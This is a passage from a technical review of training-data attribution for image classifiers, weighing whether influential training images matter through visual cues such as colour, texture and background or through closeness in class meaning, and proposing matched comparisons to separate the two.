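MoCo features come from a trained network and are not low-level image statistics. Random recolouring during training encourages the network to ignore changes of colour. The features could capture outlines, textures, poses or even breeds of dog, since a network can group objects by kind without labels. Singla and colleagues did not test rankings by colour histogram or raw pixels, so their results do not show that matching colours or backgrounds would be enough to predict the effect of removing training images.

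The experiment also tested DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity tuned to human judgements of which of two images is more like a third. The version used agreed with 95.5% of such judgements. Like MoCo, it ranked only images of the test image's class, and it did not find smaller removal sets than MoCo did. Closer agreement with human judgements therefore did not make the ranking better at predicting the effect of removal. The comparison is imperfect because the MoCo ranking used the exemplar support vector machine, while the DreamSim ranking took the closest images.

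Features from a network trained with labels did worse than MoCo features, even with the same architecture. One reason may be that a network trained to name classes discards differences within them. Ilyas and colleagues found that ten directions captured 95% of the variation in the last hidden layer of a label-trained CIFAR-10 network. That is enough to separate ten classes, but it leaves little information for distinguishing one cat from another. Features from two other self-supervised methods, SimCLR and BYOL, also beat label-trained features, though those from a third, DINO, did not when trained on CIFAR-10.

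Unlike the MoCo ranking, gradient cosine uses the classifier. It did worse overall but better on test images whose predictions could be flipped by removing fewer than 200 training images. Information from the classifier therefore seems to help most when a prediction depends on a small set of training images.

Singla and colleagues also tested the rankings on a different network, MobileNetV2, without recomputing them. The MoCo ranking gave smaller removal sets than TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000 networks, both fitted to ResNet-9. Datamodels with 300,000 networks still did best. Much of the effect of removing images therefore seems to depend on the dataset and carry over between networks.

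But the MoCo ranking would be the same for a network that recognises lemons by their shape and one that relies on the green cloth beneath them. Even if the ranking predicts the effect of removing images well on ordinary photographs, it may not reveal such a shortcut.

### Why earlier papers found feature distance weak

Ilyas et al. and Park et al. both concluded that feature distance is a poor predictor of the effects of retraining. Singla et al. present their result as contradicting this, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in their test setups.

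Ilyas and colleagues ranked training images by ordinary distance in the last hidden layer of a label-trained ResNet-9, and did not say that they restricted the ranking to the test image's class. Averaging the rankings from up to 1,000 networks did not help, so random variation between networks was probably not the main problem. The main problem was probably the choice of features, since MoCo features did better than label-trained ones even when both rankings covered a single class.

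The removal figures in the two papers are fairly close. The best baseline of Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 600 removals to flip 20% of test images, and the MoCo ranking needed fewer than 500 to flip 23%. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the papers used different test images and slightly different criteria for a flip. The papers differ more in what they compared these figures with. Both figures look poor against datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks, which needed only 40 removals to flip 20%, but the MoCo ranking looks strong against datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks.

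Park and colleagues used a different test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 640 of the 1,280 training images nearest to a test image, and between about 605 and 675 in 95% of cases. The method must predict the effect of these small variations and of which of the other 48,720 images are included, many of which may be harmful. Removal support tests the much more extreme case of losing all the nearest images at once.

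Singla and colleagues ran this test too. Similarity doesn't show the direction of a training image's effect, so they made the score positive for images of the test image's class and negative for all others. They then set all but the top 5% of scores to zero. The LDS was 0.08, the same as for TRAK with five networks. TRAK with 100 networks reached 0.22, and datamodels with 300,000 networks reached 0.56. So feature similarity can work well for finding a set of images to remove but poorly for predicting the results of random changes to the training set.

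Park and colleagues also ran a removal test in which feature similarity did poorly. They trained CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, on captioned photographs from MS COCO. For each of 100 test image-caption pairs, they removed 400 training pairs and retrained. Removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own features lowered the match score between the test image and its caption by 0.11, while removing the pairs TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 0.36.

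One test caption mentioned a couple of animals without naming the giraffes in the photograph. The nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, but TRAK gave high scores to training pairs whose captions contained the same phrase, including some without giraffes. Captions can share only some of their words, so there is no simple equivalent of restricting the candidates to one class. Visual similarity may predict the effect of removing images less well when the training signal is more detailed than a class label.

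### Variation in retraining scores

More recent comparisons on image classifiers have not settled how well feature similarity predicts the effect of removing training images. DualDA's high rank on the LDS supports combining features with labels, but DualDA weights the training images by refitting the classifier's last layer, so it depends on the classifier.

Kreer and colleagues compared their Bayesian influence function with EK-FAC, TRAK and plain gradient products on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC did about equally well and beat the other two, though TRAK used only one network. They did not include a feature-distance baseline. The variation in their LDS between random seeds matters more for this dispute.

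Chance differences between training runs limit the LDS even for a perfect method. Suppose these differences cause as much variation in a test image's output as the choice of training subset does. With one network per subset, the highest correlation that a method could expect is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. Averaging five networks per subset, as Park and colleagues did, raises this limit to $\sqrt{1/(1 + 1/5)} \approx 0.91$. (These figures are for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly.)

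Kreer and colleagues trained only one network on each of 100 subsets. Each of these networks trained for one pass over its data, while the network used to compute the scores trained for eight. For each seed, the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and gradient products used the same scored network and the same retrained networks, so an unusual network of either kind could have shifted all three methods' results together.

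Kreer and colleagues also calculated the LDS differently from Park and colleagues. For each subset, they correlated predicted and measured losses across the 10,000 test images, while the original version correlates across subsets for each test image. A method could do well on their version by predicting which test images are generally difficult, even if it could not predict how a change in the training set affects any of them.

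Such differences make LDS values from separate papers hard to compare. For TRAK with 100 ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues reported scores of up to about 0.36, while Singla and colleagues found 0.22. That gap is about as large as the one between 0.22 and the 0.08 for MoCo features. A fair test of feature similarity would score every method against the same retrained networks and repeat the comparison with several seeds.

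### Image generators

Feature similarity is also a strong baseline for image generators, but other methods can beat it. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) divided photographs of faces into 12 clusters, retrained a generator without each cluster in turn, and recorded which removal changed a generated face most. The closest cluster in the features of DINOv2, a self-supervised network, was the most influential one for 51.6% of faces, compared with 33.3% for gradient similarity and 8.3% by chance. They averaged the effects over five seeds because generators retrained with different seeds agreed on the most influential cluster only 25% of the time. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) approximated retraining by making a trained generator forget one group of images. On CIFAR-10, their method identified the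 most influential class for 72.7% of generated images, compared with 66.2% for similarity in CLIP features. For artistic styles, the figures were 45.6% and 33.8%.

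## Does the likeness come from colour and background or from features learned for the task?

In networks trained on ImageNet, the likeness probably comes mainly from features learned for the task. But those features respond to appearance, especially to the shapes of small parts of objects, so the two answers overlap. The evidence is indirect because it comes from studies of which cues classifiers rely on and which images affect them in similar ways. None of these studies tested why a particular photograph of another class helped a classifier.

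A training image of an orange may help a classifier recognise a test image of a lemon for several reasons. The network may recognise both fruits using features it learned from many classes, such as a detector for round fruit. It may instead rely on a simple cue that the two photographs happen to share, such as a warm colour or a dark background. Or only closeness in meaning may matter, and the top-ranked training images may look similar to the test image because most citrus fruits look alike.

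### Broad categories before fine ones

Kreer and colleagues conjecture that a network first learns to tell fruit from everything else and only later to tell one fruit from another. In the early stage, any photograph of fruit would teach the network to raise the logits of all the fruit classes, so training on oranges would lower the loss on lemons.

The idea comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They analysed a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output lists the item's properties, such as "can move". They broke down the correlations between items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a strength $s$ (a singular value, in mathematical terms). If training starts from very small weights, the time the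 network needs to learn a distinction is about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is the small strength at which the distinction starts. Strong distinctions therefore come first.

For example, a network might learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ because it affects many properties, while the distinction between canary and salmon has a strength of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, the network learns to separate animals from plants at about time 4.3 and the canary from the salmon at about 6.9. Between these times, it has learned that the salmon is an animal but not which animal, so it makes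 the characteristic mistake of partly predicting that the salmon can fly.

Two of the theory's assumptions don't hold for ImageNet. The theory assumes that the inputs hardly resemble one another, but photographs of lemons and oranges look alike. It also assumes that the outputs reflect the hierarchy, as when a canary and a salmon share the property "can move". An ImageNet label has a single 1 for the correct class, so the label "lemon" is no closer to "orange" than to "truck".

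If the inputs were unrelated and the labels had this form, every distinction would be equally strong and the network would learn them all at the same time. So if an ImageNet network learns "fruit" before "lemon", the grouping must come from the images. "Fruit" would then mean whatever photographs of fruit have in common, which could include rounded outlines, bright colours and kitchen tables. The broad-categories account therefore doesn't show that influence follows meaning instead of appearance.

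### How an orange could help early and harm later

The last-layer formula seems at first to contradict the conjecture. A network that has learned only "fruit" would give a lemon and an orange the same probabilities, spread over the fruit classes. With $m$ equally likely fruit classes, the product of the two residuals is $-1/m$, so the orange's effect through the last layer is harmful, and any help must come through the earlier layers.

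For example, a hypothetical network could have three classes (lemon, orange and truck) and two features. The last layer's weights are $(1, 0.2)$ for lemon, $(1, -0.2)$ for orange and $(-1, 0)$ for truck, so the first feature separates fruit from trucks and the second separates lemons from oranges. The layer before receives a signal equal to the sum of these weight vectors, each multiplied by its class's residual.

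| Stage | Probabilities for both images | Residual product (last layer) | Signal product (earlier layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/3 lemon, 1/3 orange, 1/3 truck | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| Later | 1/2 lemon, 1/2 orange, 0 truck | −0.50 | −0.04 |

At the early stage, training on the orange strengthens the "fruit" feature in every image that resembles it, which helps the network classify the lemon. Once the network assigns almost no probability to "truck" for these images, strengthening that feature no longer helps, and training on the orange only makes the lemon more likely to be classified as an orange. If the two images' activations have a product of 1 in both layers, the total score falls from $+0.07$ at the early stage to $-0.54$ at the later one.

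In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in a small linear network trained on a hierarchical set of animals and plants from Saxe and colleagues. They retrained the network without the dog and compared the loss on the other items throughout training. Including the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning later, when the network was separating mammals from birds. The Bayesian influence function and an exact derivation also gave this pattern.

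They also removed items for only a short part of training. The removal had the largest effect during the stage where the Bayesian influence score peaked. Influence therefore depends on both the image and when the network sees it.

Their theory explains the peaks. While a network is moving from an old solution to a new one, the random walk behind the Bayesian score visits both. If it spends a share $\pi$ of its time at the old solution, the move adds

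$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta L\,\Delta L_{\text{test}}$$

to the score, where each $\Delta L$ is the difference in an item's average loss between the two solutions. Suppose the walk spends half its time at each solution. If the new one lowers the loss by 0.3 on both the dog and the sparrow, the extra term is $+0.0225$, and the dog is more helpful. If it lowers the dog's loss by 0.3 but raises the sparrow's by 0.1, the term is $-0.0075$. The term is largest when the walk divides its time equally.

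Lee and colleagues saw influence change sign in language models too. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to harm each other as the models learned to tell them apart. The study did not test an image classifier, so nobody has shown that training on images of oranges helps a model recognise lemons early in training and hinders it later.

If this happens in image classifiers, a training image of an orange that helped early and harmed later could have a TracIn score near zero, because the two effects would cancel out. The score might still be a fair estimate of the image's total effect, but it wouldn't show the early help or the later harm.

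### Do image classifiers learn in this order?

Image classifiers seem to separate broad groups first. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tracked the errors of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, during training. After one pass through the data, the network already separated natural objects from man-made ones. It began to separate smaller groups in the second pass, and by the end most remaining errors were within narrow groups, such as dog breeds.

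However, much of this first sorting may happen in the early layers. Their responses changed little after the second pass, while the deeper layers took longer to settle. A linear classifier using only early-layer features separated the broad groups almost as well as the full network. Early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as edges and colours, so the first "fruit" category could be based largely on low-level appearance.

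The same work examined individual neurons in GoogLeNet, also called Inception-v1, the network used to rank the oranges and the camera. Many neurons responded to a whole group, such as birds or wheeled vehicles, but none responded clearly more to devices than to other images. A general "device" feature is therefore unlikely to explain why a camera helps with a rotary telephone. A shared part is more plausible, since a lens and a dial are both round, although several neurons together could still encode "device".

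### Colour or meaning, depending on one setting

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) changed a network's parameters at random, as the Bayesian influence function does, and correlated the resulting losses on pairs of images. The pairs came from 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the network, Inception-v1, had not trained on, so the scores measure whether the same parameters matter for both images, not the effect of training on either.

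For each image, they took the 30 others with the highest correlations, leaving out those with the same label. They calculated how often these neighbours shared a WordNet category with the image, divided by how often random images did. If 20% of a sparrow's neighbours were birds, compared with 5% of random images, this ratio would be 4. The ratio was above 1, so an image's closest neighbours from other classes tended to be related to it in meaning. It was highest for categories of intermediate breadth.

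The grouping also developed from broad to fine. There was almost no structure at the start of training. By step 710 the network had begun to separate animals from things, by step 1,388 dogs formed a cluster, and by step 5,298 the groups followed WordNet closely. This supports the broad-categories account in a real image classifier, but it doesn't show whether images in the same group helped or harmed each other.

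The result depended heavily on how strongly the calculation pulled the changed parameters back towards their trained values. With a weak pull, an image's neighbours tended to match it in average colour, and blue images had especially low correlations with orange ones. With a stronger pull, colour matches became less common and WordNet matches much more common. The network was the same throughout, so colour matches between neighbours can come from the attribution method's settings.

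The strong-pull results are probably the better guide to the trained network. A weak pull lets the parameters move further away, so the scores partly reflect networks that work less well. Kreer and colleagues used a pull of 1,000 for the lemon and its oranges, and Adam and colleagues found that their scores stabilised at pulls between 900 and 1,500. This suggests the oranges were not just an effect of a weak pull, but the comparison is rough because the two papers' other settings differed.

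Adam and colleagues left out images with the same label because their correlations were often spurious. Random changes to the last layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on all images of one class together. Ten random steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every image's label. A Bayesian ranking full of images from the test image's own class is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about that class.

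The colour measure was also crude, because it used the average colour of the whole photograph and so would miss a shared edge pattern, a texture or a small patch of yellow. The falling rate of colour matches rules out average colour as the main link at the stronger settings, but not other kinds of visual likeness.

### Do classifiers rely on texture, shape or colour?

The best-known evidence that classifiers rely on appearance comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They applied the style of one picture to another to make images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and convolutional networks to assign each of 1,280 such images to one of 16 categories.

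Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, gave the answer that matched the texture 77.9% of the time, and GoogLeNet 68.8%. ResNet-50's reliance on texture depended on its training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

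Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. The "texture" in the mixed images often included colours and pieces of outline. It also filled the background, so the images contained more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A network may also prefer texture when the two cues conflict but still classify ordinary photographs well without it.

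They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large squares breaks up the overall outline, and shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up the parts. They used a smoothing filter to reduce texture and converted images to grey to remove colour. The table gives the accuracy on the changed images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

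| Change to the image | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 shuffled squares | 83.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 36 shuffled squares | 27.6 | 61.8 | 76.3 |
| Reduced texture | 79.5 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| No colour | 92.4 | 94.8 | 99.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of parts such as an ear or a wheel. But their changes to the images were not equally strong. By their own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges between the squares. The table therefore probably exaggerates the gap between shape and texture, though basic ResNet-50 still clearly depends heavily on local detail.

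If classifiers rely on local shape, influential images from other classes should often share a part with the test image. The lens and the dial fit this, as do the rounded outlines of lemons and oranges. "Visual similarity" may therefore be too broad a term, because two photographs can share either parts or colours without sharing both.

Averages over many classes can hide a strong reliance on colour in a few. Colour could matter a lot for telling a lemon from a lime, even though a classifier doesn't need it to tell a car from a cat. In GoogLeNet, the neuron most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects, and the next most relevant neurons responded to dots, bumps and triangular shapes. The network often misclassified strawberries that were unripe or in grey photographs. It did not rely on colour for vehicles, which come in many colours.

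The features a classifier relies on also depend on the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical and aerial photographs, the medical classifiers lost much more accuracy without colour than classifiers of everyday objects did, and the aerial ones lost more without texture. So if the top training images for a skin lesion match it mainly in colour, the attribution method may be correctly reflecting the classifier's reliance on colour.

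Neither of these experiments separates an object from its background. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* found that background features helped GoogLeNet distinguish some groups, such as fish and geological formations. This is consistent with the insect photographs that shared backgrounds with their influential neighbours.

### Classes close in meaning also look alike

Visual likeness could also be a side effect of closeness in meaning, and the features in GoogLeNet show why the two are hard to separate. Features that distinguished broad groups of classes often responded to shape, pose or background. Birds, for example, share a body plan, so a neuron that detects it responds to both appearance and meaning. But colour features and some texture features responded to classes unrelated in meaning, and some neurons responded to both wheeled vehicles and mammals because of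 their similar poses.

If influence depends mainly on colour, the most influential training images for a lemon should include yellow objects from distant classes, such as school buses. If it depends on pose, a horse seen from the side could help the model classify a cart. If it depends on meaning, a halved grapefruit should rank above images that match the lemon only in colour or pose, even though it looks less like a whole lemon than some yellow objects do. The published ImageNet examples contain few matches between distant classes, which counts against colour as the only explanation.

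Classification errors follow the same pattern. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) grouped 253 ImageNet classes into ten broad categories from WordNet. ResNet-18 put images in the right broad category 96.52% of the time on average, so most of its mistakes were among related classes. Because shared and mutual errors determine the sign and size of last-layer influence, images of related classes will tend to have the largest scores, both helpful and harmful.

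But a network makes these errors on pixels, without access to WordNet. It confuses two terriers because their photographs look alike to it, and they look alike because the animals are related. So neither the agreement between influence scores and WordNet nor the agreement in the loss kernel shows that meaning has any effect beyond appearance. Showing that would require pairs of images that look equally alike but differ in how close they are in meaning.

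### Snake textures in early layers, whole snakes in later ones

Different layers of one network may also follow different kinds of likeness. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, asked which training images mattered for a concept at a given layer. They trained ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from that layer's activations. They used TRAK, with 20 networks, to score the training images by their influence on the probe's output.

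One concept was "snakes", which covers 17 ImageNet classes. Its top training images had snake-like textures at an early layer and showed whole snakes at deeper layers. The other concept was a low-level pattern, a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one. Its top images came from unrelated classes and included pomegranate seeds on a plain background, the stitching on a baseball, and fur against a smooth surface.

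An influence score for the whole network could therefore mix texture matches from the early layers with object matches from the later ones. If so, scores computed separately for each layer should give different lists for a lemon. Early layers should favour pitted or yellow surfaces of any kind, and later ones fruit. The probe results are consistent with this, since the snake probes became more accurate with depth, while those for the low-level pattern were most accurate in the middle layers.

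A retraining test weakens this evidence. Konz and colleagues removed the 10,000 training images with the highest scores for each concept, retrained the networks, and trained new probes, which detected the concepts as well as the original ones had. The whole training set contained only about 2,200 snakes, less than a quarter of the number of images removed for each concept.

Konz and colleagues conclude that networks learn a concept from many examples rather than depending on a few. If the removed images included most of the snakes, the result would also suggest that the network can build useful snake features from other classes, such as lizards or patterned fabric, which would support the idea of shared features. But the scores may have missed the images that mattered. The researchers averaged them over all the validation images, most of which did not show snakes, and trained the new probes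 on the original snake photographs. The early-layer textures are therefore suggestive, but the test did not confirm that the removed images shaped the concept.

### Wrong labels, second objects and noise

Wrong labels can explain why some images from other classes are influential, without any theory of similarity. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 ImageNet training images random wrong labels and trained Inception-v1 on the altered dataset. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of normal images when the parameters changed. This variation alone separated mislabelled from normal images well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.958.

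A method that doesn't correct for this variation will tend to give mislabelled images large scores for many test images, as it does for images with large gradients. Mislabelled images can also cluster together without being alike in colour, shape or meaning, since what they share is that the network had to memorise them.

A photograph may also contain two objects but be labelled for only one, like the photograph of a dog and a sheep that harmed the prediction for a test image of a sheep. If a photograph labelled "orange" has a lemon in the corner, its influence may come from the lemon. In that case, covering the lemon should remove most of the influence, while covering the orange should not.

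*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* found that confusions between unrelated classes often point to problems in the data, while frequent confusions between similar classes often mean that the classes overlap in meaning. The same may be true of influence. If the most influential training image for a lemon is a truck, that is a good reason to look for a wrong label or a hidden lemon, but an orange in the same position would not be.

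Finally, the score could be an estimation error. If a Bayesian score is a correlation based on the equivalent of 100 independent measurements, its random error is about 0.1. Among a million training images, the largest error would be nearly five times that, so an unrelated image could reach a correlation of almost 0.5 by chance. In that case, repeating the calculation with new random numbers would rank a different image first.

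Noise cannot easily explain a whole row of similar images, such as round fruit, because random errors would not consistently select one kind of image. It could explain one odd image among several sensible ones, or a score whose sign differs between methods when the true effect is close to zero.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can be true at the same time, even for a single orange.

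| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns broad categories first | Oranges help lemons early in training and harm them once the network starts to separate the two fruits | Lee and colleagues confirmed the reversal in a small linear network. Image classifiers learn broad groups first, but nobody has measured the change of sign in one |
| The classifier relies on colour, texture or local shape | Objects from distant classes with the same cue are influential too, and removing the cue changes both the prediction and the ranking | Burgert and colleagues found strong reliance on local shape and less on colour, with large differences between types of image |
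| The classifier relies on the background | Influence falls when the background changes and the object stays the same | GoogLeNet has background features for some groups, and some insect photographs share backgrounds with their influential neighbours |
| Influence follows meaning, and related classes look alike | Among equally similar-looking images, those closer in meaning have more influence | Adam and colleagues found agreement with WordNet, but did not hold appearance constant |
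| Early layers match textures and later layers match objects | The top images change when one scores each layer separately | Konz and colleagues saw this for snakes, but removing the top images had no effect |
| The training image has a wrong label | Correcting the label changes or reverses the influence | Mislabelled images are common among influential ones |
| The photograph contains a second object | Covering that object removes the influence | One published example, with a dog and a sheep |
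| The score is an estimation error | The image drops out of the list when one repeats the calculation | Likely for some single images, unlikely for whole rows of similar ones |

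## How can visual and semantic similarity be measured and separated statistically?

To separate visual from semantic similarity, one can compare training images that are equally similar to the test image in one way but not in the other. If oranges that look like a test lemon have different influence scores from oranges that don't, their label cannot explain the difference. If lemons and oranges that look equally like the test lemon have different scores, class is the more likely explanation, provided the measure of appearance is good enough. This analysis needs no retraining, only stored influence scores, the images and their labels, and preferably each training image's loss and gradient length. None of the attribution papers discussed so far includes it, but neuroscientists have used similar designs.

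### Measures of visual similarity

A colour histogram records the share of an image's pixels in each of several colour ranges. Lab is a good choice of colour space because equal distances in it look roughly equal to people. It has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. A simple way to compare two histograms is to add up the smaller of the two shares in each range. If a photograph of a lemon on a black table is 60% black and 40% yellow, and one of a road sign at night is 70% black and 30% yellow, the overlap is $0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9$ out of 1. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) instead uses the difference in average colour. This is simpler but cruder, since a picture that is half red and half green has the same average as a plain olive one.

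An edge-orientation histogram sorts pixels by the direction in which brightness changes, with more weight for sharper edges. Computing one for each square of a grid also roughly records where the edges are. To compare backgrounds, one can use a segmentation program to find and remove the object's pixels, then compare the colours and edges of the rest. The comparison should ignore the hole, because its outline would reveal the object's shape.

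LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two images through a network trained to classify photographs, compares their activations at several layers and combines the differences with learned weights. *CLPIPS* (2026) points out that the result is a single number, which doesn't show whether colour, composition, style or content made the images similar. DreamSim was trained on human judgements of generated pictures from the same category, so people had to judge similarity by colour, pose or layout.

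Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, avoided measures based on human judgement because people may not keep appearance and meaning apart. But simple pixel distance is also flawed, because shifting a photograph by one pixel can change its distance to every other image.

Features from CLIP and DINO mix visual and semantic similarity. According to *DiffSim* (2024), both sets of features emphasise an image's category over the finer details of its appearance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) cites evidence that nearest neighbours in CLIP's features share both meaning and style. CLIP is therefore a poor choice for measuring either kind of similarity alone, because if influence rises with CLIP similarity, the cause could be either one.

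### Measures of semantic similarity

Label match is 1 if two images have the same label and 0 otherwise, so an orange and a truck both score 0 against a lemon. WordNet distance is the number of steps between two classes in the WordNet hierarchy. Lemon and orange are two steps apart, through "citrus", so the usual conversion from distance $d$ to similarity, $1/(1+d)$, gives them a similarity of $1/3$. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) provides tables of WordNet similarity for all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100 and in Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet.

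A text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, can also compare class names. It should be trained only on text, since CLIP's text encoder learned to match text with pictures. Names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and "orange" is both a fruit and a colour.

| Measure | What it captures | How it mixes appearance and meaning |
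|---|---|---|
| Lab colour histogram | The colours in an image, wherever they are | Many classes have a typical colour |
| Edge-orientation histogram | Outlines and texture | Shape is part of what defines many classes |
| Background without the object | The setting | Related animals often share a habitat |
| LPIPS | Patterns at matching positions | Its network learned from class labels |
| DreamSim | Colour, pose and layout | Its features come partly from CLIP and DINO |
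| Label match | Whether two classes are identical | Images of one class usually look alike |
| WordNet distance | How closely two classes are related | Related animals have similar bodies |
| Text similarity of class names | Wider associations, such as lemon and juicer | Texts also describe what things look like |

### How much do appearance and meaning overlap?

Brust and Denzler compared semantic and visual similarity across all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100 to see how much they overlap. They measured semantic similarity with five formulas based on WordNet, and visual similarity with two kinds of pixel difference, an index of structural similarity, GIST (a summary of a scene's coarse layout), and how often five trained classifiers confused the two classes.

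The five semantic measures agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, partly because they all rely on the WordNet hierarchy. The average for the five visual measures was only 0.17. The choice of visual measure therefore matters much more than the choice of semantic measure, and an effect that is absent with one visual measure may still appear with another.

The combined visual and semantic measures correlated at 0.23, compared with 0.17 between visual similarity and label match alone. WordNet therefore predicts appearance slightly better than knowing only whether two classes are the same. The 0.23 may overstate how closely semantic similarity tracks appearance, because the visual measure includes the classifiers' confusions, which correlated with the semantic measure at 0.39. These figures are class averages, so the correlation could differ for individual photographs.

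Such a weak link suggests that many pairs are close in only one way. Brust and Denzler's example is an orchid and a sunflower, which are close in meaning but look different. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives the opposite case of a soccer ball and a football helmet, which a network treats as similar although they are far apart in WordNet. Backgrounds can also produce such pairs. The three strongest disagreements in CIFAR-100 all paired "forest" with an animal usually photographed against a forest-like background.

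### Pictures that separate shape from category

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study whether a brain region responds to what an object is or to how it looks. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two sets of grey pictures on plain backgrounds in which shape and category varied independently. One set had 32 pictures of animals and other objects, half of them elongated and half compact. The other had six categories, such as tools and fruit, with nine shapes in each. In the second set, every object has a partner of similar shape in another category (*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*).

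Zeman and colleagues checked that the two image sets separated shape from category. A simple classifier using GIST predicted an object's shape group with 87.5% accuracy in the first set and 69% in the second, but predicted category no better than chance. Volunteers also arranged the pictures on a screen, once by shape and once by meaning. The two arrangements were unrelated in the second set but correlated at 0.48 in the first, so the analysis of the first set used partial correlation to correct for the overlap.

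They then compared both arrangements with the activations of four ImageNet networks. Shape information was usually present from the first layer, while category information became clear only in the last few. In the last layer, the correlations for the second set were 0.28 to 0.36 for shape and 0.24 to 0.37 for category. Influence scores computed from last-layer features therefore probably reflect both shape and category. Human brain activity showed a similar shift, with relatively more information about shape in the primary visual cortex and more about category further along the visual pathway.

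These results concern features rather than influence, and the grey pictures leave out colour and background. An image can influence a network only if the network trained on it, so researchers cannot compute influence scores for specially designed pictures without first training a network on them. They can instead select photographs with suitable combinations of appearance and class from an existing training set.

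### A two-by-two comparison for each test image

For each test image, training images can be sorted into four groups by whether they share its class and whether they look similar to it. The top images shown in galleries mostly share the class and look similar. For example, Zhu and Cangelosi describe the most helpful images for their samosa as other samosas with the same triangular shape, golden-brown colour and style of plating. Every explanation predicts that such images will score highly, so the other three groups are more informative.

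"Near" must mean the same distance for lemons as for other images. The nearest 5% of lemons would usually be closer to the test lemon than the nearest 5% of all other images, so comparing these two groups would make part of the visual effect look like a class effect.

Researchers can easily find images from other classes that are close to a test image in pixel distance. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hanawa and colleagues, most nearest neighbours were not from the class predicted for the test image. With DreamSim, some test images may have no near neighbours from other classes. The comparison has to exclude these test images, and researchers should report how many it excluded.

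The four groups should also match on gradient length and training loss, because images with long gradients can rank highly for many unrelated test images. One way to match them is to divide the training images into bands with similar values and take equal numbers from each group within every band. Matching can remove part of a real visual effect, since an unusual-looking lemon may have a high loss because of its appearance, so the comparison is worth doing both with and without it.

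The table shows four possible results, with invented average scores. The visual effect is the average difference between near and far images, and the class effect is the average difference between same-class and other-class images. The interaction is the near-far difference within the class minus the near-far difference outside it.

| Pattern | Same class, near | Same class, far | Other class, near | Other class, far | Visual effect | Class effect | Interaction |
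|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Class only | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both, independently | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful lookalikes | 6 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the harmful-lookalike case, closer visual resemblance makes training images of the same class more helpful and those of other classes more harmful. These effects cancel out, so the average visual effect is zero even though appearance matters in both groups.

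### Signed and absolute scores

Absolute scores show the effect of appearance in the last row. If all the scores within each group have the same sign, the groups' average absolute scores are 6, 2, 6 and 2, which gives a visual effect of 4 and a class effect of 0. Appearance determines the size of the score here and class determines its sign, so a study needs to analyse both signed and absolute scores.

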